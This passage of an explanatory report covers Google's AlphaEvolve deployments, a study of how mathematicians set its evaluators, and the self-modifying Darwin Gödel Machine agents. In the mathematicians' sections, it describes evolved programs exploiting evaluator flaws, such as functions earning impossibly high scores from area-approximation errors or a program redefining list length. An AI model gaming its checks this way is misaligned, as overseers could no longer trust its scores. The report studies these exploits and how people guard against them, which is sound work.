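|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

Machine A scores worst because the job would leave it with 48 gigabytes of free memory and only one core to use it. C scores better than B because it has more room, whereas best fit would choose B. Borg's decision also depends on objectives outside the formula.

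The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres, which scored each candidate by replaying historical snapshots of jobs and machine capacity. The team then tested the winner on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. It did better than the existing function, so Google deployed it across the whole fleet and then measured its effect there. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announcement (14 May 2025) says the function had been in production for over a year, so Google adopted it within about five months of publishing FunSearch.

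Google decided to adopt the formula, but Novikov and colleagues do not name who approved it or describe a separate code review. They give two reasons why the change carried little risk. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so even a bad formula could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Engineers can also read the formula, predict what it will do and debug it. Google preferred it to a rival approach based on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, because the formula was easier to understand and performed better.

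### What the 0.7% measures

According to Novikov and colleagues, the new rule recovers otherwise stranded computing resources equal, on average, to 0.7% of Google's whole fleet. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be like adding 7,000. Google does not give the size of its fleet alongside the figure, but even a small fraction of its computing capacity is worth a great deal.

The figure measures capacity, so it does not show that jobs run faster or that Google uses 0.7% less electricity. It also does not show how much of Google's software comes from search loops, because the whole gain comes from one function of a few lines. The figure compares the new rule with the previous one, and Google has not reported what its engineers could have achieved by hand with the same simulator. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain required an evolutionary search and how much came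 from revisiting an old rule. The phrase "would otherwise be stranded" also depends on an estimate of what would have happened under the old rule, and the white paper does not explain how Google made it. The later measurements agree with the simulator, which is reassuring, but both are Google's own.

### Faster training, attention and a chip circuit

Google's other results from 2025 concern the hardware and software that run its AI models. One involves a kernel, a small program that a chip runs over and over, which multiplies matrices while Gemini is being trained. The chip has to split each large matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape, the chip's memory and details of the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on Google's own AI chips, called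 TPUs (tensor processing units), with matrix shapes that the team had collected automatically from the kernel's users. The team used half of these shapes in the search and kept the other half to check that the rule also worked on shapes outside the search.

The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. Google put the rule into production, so Gemini now helps speed up its own training. But the loop changed only how the chip divides the calculation, not what Gemini learns, and Google's staff chose speed as the goal. Google's announcement compares days of automated experiments with weeks of expert effort, while its white paper compares them with several months.

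The team also used AlphaEvolve to speed up FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers normally leave alone. For one configuration of one model, it made the main kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The evaluator checked each candidate's output against the original code's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Google presented this as a demonstration and did not report putting the faster code into use, so this report treats it as a research result.

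In a third case, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for TPUs, written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Standard design software used later in the process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. Novikov and colleagues see the main benefit as finding it earlier.

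### The record of May 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. The clearest new deployment is in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner writes new data to storage in sorted files and later merges those files, which rewrites much of the same data. Its write amplification is the ratio of the total data it writes to the data users asked it to write. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for merging and lowered this ratio by 20%.

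Google DeepMind also reports that new compiler optimization strategies reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%. AlphaEvolve contributed less directly here, as it "provided insights for" those strategies. If engineers turned the insights into code themselves, the final compiler rules are not strictly evolved artifacts. People outside Google can't tell from the announcement whether they did, so this is a doubtful example of evolved software.

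AlphaEvolve also helped find better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data a computer drops from its fast memory when it needs space. The search took two days, whereas earlier work had taken people months of concerted effort. Google DeepMind does not say whether or where it uses the policies.

Google now uses AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, mentions a circuit design so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into the chip. He does not make clear whether this is the circuit from 2025. If it is, the result is less striking than it sounds, because ordinary design software found the same saving.

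In the same account, Google DeepMind lists improvements to AI models outside Google's infrastructure. After AlphaEvolve worked on DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%, and Google DeepMind reports that scientists at the sequencing company PacBio are benefiting. A neural network for planning the flow of power through an electricity grid found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google DeepMind does not mention a grid operator that uses it. In both cases the loop helped improve a narrow-purpose AI model, which is closer to evolving AI itself than improving a scheduling formula is.

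### Release to Google's customers

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers on 9 December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026), also published on 9 July, confirms both releases.

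Several early users have reported results through Google, at quite different stages of adoption:

| Company | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | Training program for one of its largest models | Training speed doubled, with better model quality | Applied to the company's own training pipeline |
| FM Logistic, warehousing | Routes through a warehouse | 10.4% better routing, over 15,000 km less travel a year | Company describes faster order processing |
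| Coolblue, online retail | 28-day forecast of demand | Forecast error more than 5% lower | Comparison with the forecast in production |
| Kinaxis, supply-chain software | Forecasting and optimisation algorithms | Accuracy measures over 22% better, running time over 90% shorter | Early tests on benchmark data |
| Infineon, semiconductors | Parts of chip design | No figure | Initial experiments |

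Klarna's search covered nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, and its engineers say it made deep changes to the program's structure that none of them would have tried. If so, the search did more than save labour. FM Logistic improved on a route planner it had already optimised heavily. But only the first two rows come close to showing an evolved program in regular use, and Kinaxis's much larger numbers come from tests.

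InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that every performance figure in the July announcement comes from Google or a customer, with no independent benchmarks. Companies with disappointing results have little reason to appear in such an announcement, so it cannot show how often the method works. Google's accounts also differ slightly, which is another reason for caution. In May, Google DeepMind reported a 10% gain in accuracy for the advertising group WPP, but in July a WPP data scientist put the gain at 5 to 10%, depending on the use.

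### Who writes the evaluator and who approves the result

Cloud customers have to provide the evaluator, which can run on their own computers. Google's service sends candidate programs, the customer's machine scores them, and only the scores need to go back. A company can build much of its own judgement into the evaluator, as Coolblue did. Its evaluator combined forecast accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over all 28, and gave an especially heavy penalty to forecasts that were too low, because they could leave the shop without stock. A search that used average error alone might have favoured a different program.

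People can also still decide what to release. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision", according to engineering director Dmitrii Batkovich. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that in mathematics, too, the user typically supplies the evaluator. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts may need months to work out what the evaluator should reward.

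Google says less about its own systems. The white paper mentions that human experts checked the FlashAttention code and the TPU circuit. The May 2026 account credits many collaborators but does not identify who wrote the evaluators for Spanner, the compiler work or the cache policies, or who approved their release. The acknowledgements in *Magellan* (2026), a paper on compiler rules found with AlphaEvolve, do name six people who supplied the optimisation problems.

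Gorantala and colleagues document the whole process for one project, in which they used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption. This encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital, for example, could have a cloud company analyse patient records that the company cannot read. This encryption is rarely practical because calculations require hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times more computation. The team, mainly at Google, started from well-optimised programs for TPUs and tried to make them faster.

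People made the important choices before the search began. They decided which parts of the code AlphaEvolve could change, and described the chip and possible strategies in the prompt. They also steered the model towards better use of the hardware and away from inventing new cryptographic methods. When they let AlphaEvolve optimise a single operation, such as multiplying polynomials, the complete calculation did not get faster, so they let it change more of the program and scored it on how long the complete calculation took.

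In the main experiment, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. Only programs that passed could earn a score for speed, which the evaluator measured on a real TPU. Where the search could also alter the settings of the encryption scheme, a further check required at least 128-bit security, a common standard that makes guessing the key infeasible. An early version of the evaluator did not test every value in a small lookup table, so a program could pass without handling all of them correctly. The team found the problem and extended the test to the whole table.

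In less than 24 hours of search on 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve cut the time for the central operation of one encryption scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest saving came from removing a conversion between number formats. The conversion was unnecessary because the values always lay between 0 and 255, which the existing format could represent. Finding this took knowledge of both the mathematics and the chip, and human engineers do not reliably have both. In a second encryption scheme, two operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

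A human programmer reviews the highest-scoring program and merges it into the original library before others can deploy it. Gorantala and colleagues regard this review as a bottleneck and would like software to take over part of it by checking that the new code always does the same as the old. They describe such a check as an unsolved research problem, so the programmer's approval is still needed.

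## How mathematicians set AlphaEvolve's goals

Google's encryption team had to revise its evaluator, and a Google DeepMind study of mathematicians suggests that such revisions are normal. People often learn what an evaluator should reward only after seeing what a search does with their first version, and AI models now write much of that version.

### A study by the tool's makers

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which first appeared in May 2026, Alex Bäuerle, Adam Connors and colleagues spent nine months turning AlphaEvolve from a command-line program into a website, with help from in-house mathematicians and machine-learning researchers. They then opened it to 11 outside mathematicians. All were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely write code. In three months, the 11 mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, an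 average of about 200 each, on problems they chose themselves.

Each participant began with a 45-minute session in which the team helped them formulate a first question. After three or four weeks of use, the team interviewed participants about how they had worked and what had gone wrong. Two researchers separately sorted the interviews and messages into themes, then compared their results, using the experiment records as context.

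The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the website contributed to the mathematicians' results. Its authors also built the tool and chose which remarks to quote. Participants could write to AlphaEvolve's developers at any time and had no strict limits on computing costs, advantages most users cannot expect. These conditions favour the tool, so the difficulties participants reported are more convincing than their praise.

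### The three things a user supplies

A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function during a run, unlike some systems that revise their own.

The wording of the problem can greatly affect what AlphaEvolve finds. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the team told AlphaEvolve how small a certain kind of set could be, but not how to build one, and it then found much smaller sets than before. But the problem statement only influences which programs Gemini proposes, while the evaluator determines which survive. Bérczi writes in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), one of the papers that came out of the study, that changing the evaluator "changes the meaning of the experiment".

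Choosing an evaluator is easiest when mathematicians already have a number they want to maximise. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of orderings of n objects with the largest possible "d-invariant", a number that a computer can calculate quickly. Their own best construction gave about 2n. They still had to decide which values of n to score. With FunSearch, they scored programs on a single value of n. One program achieved a d-invariant of 17 for n = 11 but only 13 for n = 13, where their own construction gives 21.

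The mathematicians set AlphaEvolve's score as the average of the results for every n from 10 to 50, and asked in the prompt for a general construction. An overnight run found one whose result grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. For n = 32 it gives 80, compared with 60 for the earlier construction. The team then proved that the pattern holds for every power of two. They knew from the start what they wanted to maximise, and only had to choose a score that rewarded general solutions.

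### Reframing the kissing-number problem

The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, where six coins fit around a seventh, and 12 in three. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions, they try to raise the lower bound by finding an arrangement with more spheres than the record.

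Bäuerle and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is poorly suited to a problem statement such as a request for a new lower bound on the kissing number in 24 dimensions. That request cannot succeed because the number is known to be exactly 196,560. Even in dimensions where a better bound may exist, such a request does not specify what kind of program to evolve or how to score it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* fixes the number of spheres and measures their overlap, because counting the spheres in each valid arrangement would give a near miss no credit. Every sphere has radius 1, and the centres of the outer spheres are at distance 2 from the middle. Each pair of outer spheres whose centres are a distance d apart, with d less than 2, adds 2 − d to the penalty. The arrangement is valid if the total penalty is zero.

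Six coins evenly spaced around a central coin have a penalty of 0. Seven evenly spaced coins have a penalty of about 1.85. If six coins are placed as before and the seventh lies exactly on top of one of them, the penalty is 2. No arrangement of seven coins is valid, but the penalty still ranks the invalid arrangements, so the search can move toward better ones.

Google's experts also found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it for programs that search for arrangements, rather than for an arrangement itself. Each program ran for a limited time, such as 100 seconds, and tried to improve the best arrangement so far. One slow call to Gemini could then produce a program that tested millions of arrangements with little compute. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Other AI agents have since raised the record to 604.

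The mathematicians adopted this approach after failing on another problem, the first they tried. They had asked AlphaEvolve to propose a function directly. It eventually produced highly irregular functions that earned impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's approximation of areas. The team would now have programs search among simple step functions, which make such errors harder to exploit.

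In the kissing-number case, the experts wanted more spheres throughout and learned how to turn that goal into a program and a score. This supports a narrower claim than the study's main one.

### Changing the goal after seeing the results

Bäuerle and colleagues argue that users also discover the goal itself by running experiments, a process the researchers call intentmaking. Participants typically did short runs, changing the setup after looking at the results, before committing to a run of several days.

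One participant wanted to find the smallest number of flat cuts that would slice every edge of a shape. The search stalled because a program's score improved only when it saved a whole cut. The participant asked about giving partial credit, but warned that a solution slicing 99% of the edges might look nothing like one that sliced them all. A member of Google's team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while complete ones still scored best. Finding a suitable criterion required both the participant's understanding of the mathematics and the Google employee's understanding of how AlphaEvolve responds to scores.

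Bérczi gives a fuller record of such changes in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another paper from the study. A singularity is a point where a shape is not smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove singularities by repeating an operation called blowing up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a measure of a singularity's severity that falls with each step and cannot fall forever. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for such a measure in a simplified simulation of a setting where the usual ones fail.

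| What the evaluator required | Result | Bérczi's next change |
|---|---|---|
| The measure falls at every step | The search made almost no progress | Allow delays |
| A new low within a fixed number of steps, on a broad set of cases | A typical leading candidate solved only 14 cases | Keep to one family of singularities |
| A new low within five steps, on 71 cases from that family | A function passed all 71 | Require whole numbers, which cannot shrink forever |
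| The same, in whole numbers | A function passed all 71 | Add harder cases after OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found a counterexample |
| The same, on 100 cases | A function passed all 100 | None; he published a conjecture |

Bérczi says these choices took more time than any other part of the project. While making them, he gave up looking for a measure that falls at every step and accepted a weaker kind, after seeing that the search could not make progress otherwise. The weaker kind would still prove that the process ends if it worked for every case.

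Someone who keeps changing a test until a program passes may end up with a test that is too easy. Bérczi guarded against this by adding harder cases whenever a function passed too easily. He also treats the final result as a conjecture, because 100 successes in a simplified simulation do not prove a general rule.

### Drafts from one AI model and checks by another

Participants in the study typed a description of the problem, and an AI assistant drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator, often with code for drawing the results. Google had written its experts' experience into the assistant's instructions, so the assistant steered them towards setups that had worked before, such as the time-limited search for kissing numbers.

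A second AI agent checked the draft for known ways of exploiting an evaluator. The user could run the code briefly, inspect the scores and pictures, and edit the code or ask the assistant for changes. These trial runs mattered because the drafts were sometimes wrong and a full experiment could take thousands of language model calls.

According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the checking agent caught common exploits before experiments began, though they acknowledge limited evidence for how well their tools work. Exploits remained common. In one case, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. The checking agent had a list of exploits Google's team had already seen, but the search could produce new ones.

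Bérczi worked in much the same way. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 wrote his evaluator for the singularity problem, and he repeatedly checked and edited it. In early runs, some functions scored well by using a count of how many simulation steps had passed. He removed such clues and added a test that the same input always gave the same output.

One task in Bérczi's combinatorics paper was to reconstruct a network from copies that each lacked one point. An early evaluator compared networks with a quick test that could treat two different networks as identical. A program might therefore have passed the test without solving the problem, so Bérczi replaced it with an exact comparison. He also scrambled the labels several times and counted only the worst score. He made about ten runs for each of the paper's three problems, partly to close such loopholes.

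### What it means to approve a draft

If an AI model drafts the evaluator and a person approves it, people still set the fitness criterion in the sense that they can reject the draft, but they may contribute much less to its content than "set" suggests. The model first proposes what counts as success, and the person's main task is to recognise a bad proposal. One participant "deliberately didn't spend too long" deciding what to ask for, because it seemed easier to see what the assistant guessed and correct it.

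Setting the goal and judging the results can be enough to keep a person in control, as it is for a dog breeder. The participating mathematicians often knew roughly what a good answer would look like, and many judged results from pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced, without reading the code. They could also learn from a bad evaluator by running it, and they often restarted experiments. In Bérczi's work, a perfect score was not treated as final but prompted a search for counterexamples.

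A person's approval means less when they cannot spot errors. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write the code themselves. Another had only just learned that users could edit the code by hand. A third complained that when asked to update one function, the assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Someone who doesn't read code might not notice such damage unless it produced a strange result. Expertise in the subject also matters, and Bérczi says his three combinatorics problems were partly outside his field.

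AI models also contributed to Bérczi's criterion. Besides the counterexample from GPT-5.2 Pro, he used models to generate and expand sets of test cases. Earlier AlphaEvolve runs had suggested a new way to measure singularities, which he added to the information available to the search. His evaluator then penalised any function that did not fall when this measurement fell. Bérczi chose to use the suggestion, but an earlier search had helped shape what later searches selected for.

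Google's staff also influence the criterion through the instructions they give the drafting assistant and the checking agent, so a user who accepts a draft accepts some of Google's judgement about what makes a good experiment. The study does not measure how large this influence is. It recorded every evaluation function but does not report how many drafts participants changed before running them, or how many serious errors they missed. Those figures would show much more clearly whether participants' approval was a real check.

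Businesses can now divide the work in the same way. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes a coding assistant that guides customers through setup after a request as short as asking for a model's code to run faster. An AI consultant can advise them on building the evaluator. A company that pays for every run has more reason than the mathematicians did to accept an early draft, and a business goal such as customer satisfaction is harder to check than a mathematical construction.

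## The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research project, each coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code, edits its own code to make its successors. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, improves scheduling rules, forecasts and mathematical constructions, while the system that writes the variants stays largely as its developers built it. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with one simple agent that solved 20% of a set of real programming problems and produced one that solved 50%. People still wrote the tests and the rules of selection, and the resulting agents were not used outside the laboratory.

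### The machine that waits for a proof

The name comes from a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One works on the machine's task, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs about the program itself. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

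Such proofs need axioms, the statements from which a proof may start. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever is known about its surroundings, and its utility, the quantity it has to maximise. A typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present moment to the end of the machine's life at time T:

utility = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The searcher tests pairs of a replacement program and a proof until one proof shows that switching to the new program now gives higher utility than leaving the old one running. The utility of leaving the old program running takes into account everything it might still find. Suppose a machine solves one puzzle a minute and has 1,000 minutes left. A rewrite that takes 100 minutes to install and then doubles its speed would raise the total from 1,000 puzzles to 1,800. But if 50 more minutes of searching would turn up a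 rewrite that takes just as long to install and triples the original speed, waiting would give 2,600 puzzles, so the machine could not prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, given its axioms and utility function, so it cannot get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

Requiring proof is also the design's main weakness. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore some useful rewrites, and a real machine must also find its proofs with limited time and memory. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. Yet programmers improve software every day without such proofs, by making a change and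 testing the result.

### Why tests replace the proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-modifying system that works this way and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The team came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. Its senior members included Jeff Clune, who had helped invent MAP-Elites.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the original demand for proof an impractical assumption. Its example of an unprovable improvement is a new tool for a coding agent. Even the effect of a tool that seems obviously useful, such as one that lets the agent run tests on its code, depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new tool will help, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change, gives the new agent a set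 of programming tasks and counts how many it solves.

Tests are much easier to obtain than proofs, but they establish less. A score covers only the tasks in the test, and it varies from run to run because language models give varying answers. It also measures only the current agent, whereas Schmidhuber's utility takes account of later rewrites. An edit that lowers the score may still make a larger gain possible later. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by keeping an archive of agents, including many that are not the best, so the search can return to them.

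### One round of the loop

The run starts with a single agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model tools and a working procedure. The loop changes only the scaffold. The first scaffold is deliberately simple, with one tool that runs commands and another that can only display, create or overwrite whole files.

After choosing a parent from the archive, the system uses OpenAI's model o1 to find something to improve. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the official tests with their results. In the prompt they wrote for this step, Zhang and colleagues ask o1 to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix for the particular task, and to describe it as a request that a software engineer could carry out.

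The parent then receives this request and a copy of its own code, and makes the change as it would in any other software project. The method uses coding agents because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at improving itself.

The system tests the new agent, or child, in stages. In the main experiment, the child first gets ten tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive gets a further 140. The stages save money, since running an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

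A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it does not outperform its parent. Nearly half of the children in the main experiment failed this requirement because edits had broken them.

### Choosing the parent

The system picks parents at random, with chances that depend on two things: the share of tasks an agent has solved, α, and the number of working children it already has, n. The appendix to the paper gives the formula:

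s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

weight = s × h

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor, s, rewards high scores and rises steeply as α approaches one half. The second, h, favours agents that have had few children. For an invented archive of three agents, the calculation is:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | s | h | Weight | Chance |
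|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 35% |

C has the best score, but B is the most likely parent because C already has four children. If C had none, its chance of being chosen would be 73%. Even A, which solves far fewer tasks than the others, has about one chance in six. The search excludes only agents with perfect scores, so it never entirely abandons a lineage.

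### What 80 new agents achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop on two collections of tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects on GitHub, and people had checked that each one was solvable. An agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages, and most of the exercises involve writing one file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made all the edits to the agents and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while the cheaper o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks.

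Each run produced one new agent in each of 80 iterations. The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, and the strongest commercial agents of the time did better than either. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, well above that of Aider, a popular agent that people had developed and tested on this benchmark for over a year.

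The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the small set of tasks used during the search, about seven points higher than on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal when a search picks the highest of many scores, as with the merged models. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be slightly inflated for the same reason, because the 200 tasks used to measure it also helped identify the best agents.

The changes were ordinary software engineering. One edit in the winning SWE-bench lineage made the agent check whether its solution was empty or altered only test files and, if so, try again, for a total of up to three attempts. Other edits let it view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Later agents generated several solutions, used another call to a language model to pick the best, and took earlier attempts into account when making new ones. Twice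 along this lineage, a child scored lower than its parent, so a loop that accepted only improvements would have rejected it.

Making several attempts also costs more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the first one, although price and performance did not always rise together. Part of the gain may therefore come from spending more computation on each task.

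### Separating self-improvement from selection

The team also ran ablations, experiments in which one component of the system is removed or simplified. The scores below are percentages of the tasks used in the search. The starting agent solved 20.0% of these tasks on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
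| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

In a version of the system where the starting agent made every edit, better agents still evolved but were never used as editors. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not require agents to improve themselves. The other 11 points are evidence of self-improvement in the stricter sense, where better agents make better changes. The share of children that could still edit code also supports this, at 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing.

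In these experiments, removing the archive of varied parent agents hurt performance more than stopping agents from editing themselves. Without the archive, the search gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because later agents inherited earlier bad edits.

The comparison has two limitations. Zhang and colleagues repeated runs of the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The differences between versions on Polyglot are too large for that variation to explain, but the variation on SWE-bench is unknown. The versions also ran for the same number of iterations but on different budgets. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. With twice the money, the simpler versions might have narrowed the gap, although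 the one without self-improvement made most of its progress early and then slowed down.

### Other models, benchmarks and languages

An agent that has merely adapted to one model or one set of tasks should lose its advantage elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the language model inside the scaffold or by moving the agent to the other benchmark:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
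|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench passed this test. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original scaffold, but it solved three times as many tasks in the evolved one. On Polyglot, the same agent did almost as well as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark.

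The Polyglot agent's improvements carried over much less. With either Claude model, its advantage was just over one point, or about three tasks out of 225. That is weak evidence that the improvements are general, although Zhang and colleagues take these results too as a sign that they are. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in languages such as C++ as one evolved on tasks in all the benchmark's languages.

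### Do good coders make good parents?

The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at producing improved descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that coding scores predict the success of descendants perfectly, and 0 that they do not predict it at all. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot.

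Their own system rates a parent by the test results of its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. A is the better coder, but its clade has passed 14 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18 of 30, so B is the more promising parent. This measure had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best result among the descendants, after the researchers removed the test results that would have made the prediction circular.

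Wang and colleagues also proved that a system could make the same decisions as the original theoretical Gödel machine if it could predict exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be on average. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters.

The new rule saved time more clearly than it raised scores. The team ran both systems with newer models, GPT-5 for the edits and GPT-5 mini for the tasks, starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the new system 56.7%, a difference of two problems, but the new system needed less than half the processor time. The weak correlations matter more, because Sakana AI presents higher coding scores as a sign that an agent has also become better at improving itself. If the scores only weakly predict how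 well an agent's descendants perform, there is less reason to expect each improvement to speed up the next.

In the original system, each edit is based on a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also lets an agent compare its own logs from two tasks, or its log with that of an agent from another lineage that tried the same task. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, 24 edits raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. Wang and colleagues' method reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and tests. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evolved scaffold solved 96.9% of the full benchmark.

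The gain on 60 SWE-bench tasks was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%. Liu and colleagues note that high costs limited the number of independent runs, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the general aim of this research as exploring the design of harnesses, another word for scaffolds. The loops search for better ways to use a language model without improving the model itself.

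### Coding agents since 2025

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. By February 2026, leading models had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the total, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems and answers had also appeared in models' training data. This exposure matters more for the Darwin Gödel Machine's absolute score than for its improvement, because the same model, with the same training data, powered both the first agent and the last.

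OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Private company code is still harder for agents. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best agent in September succeeded 38.8% of the time, though on only ten tasks. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had helped its engineers complete software migrations they could not otherwise have attempted.

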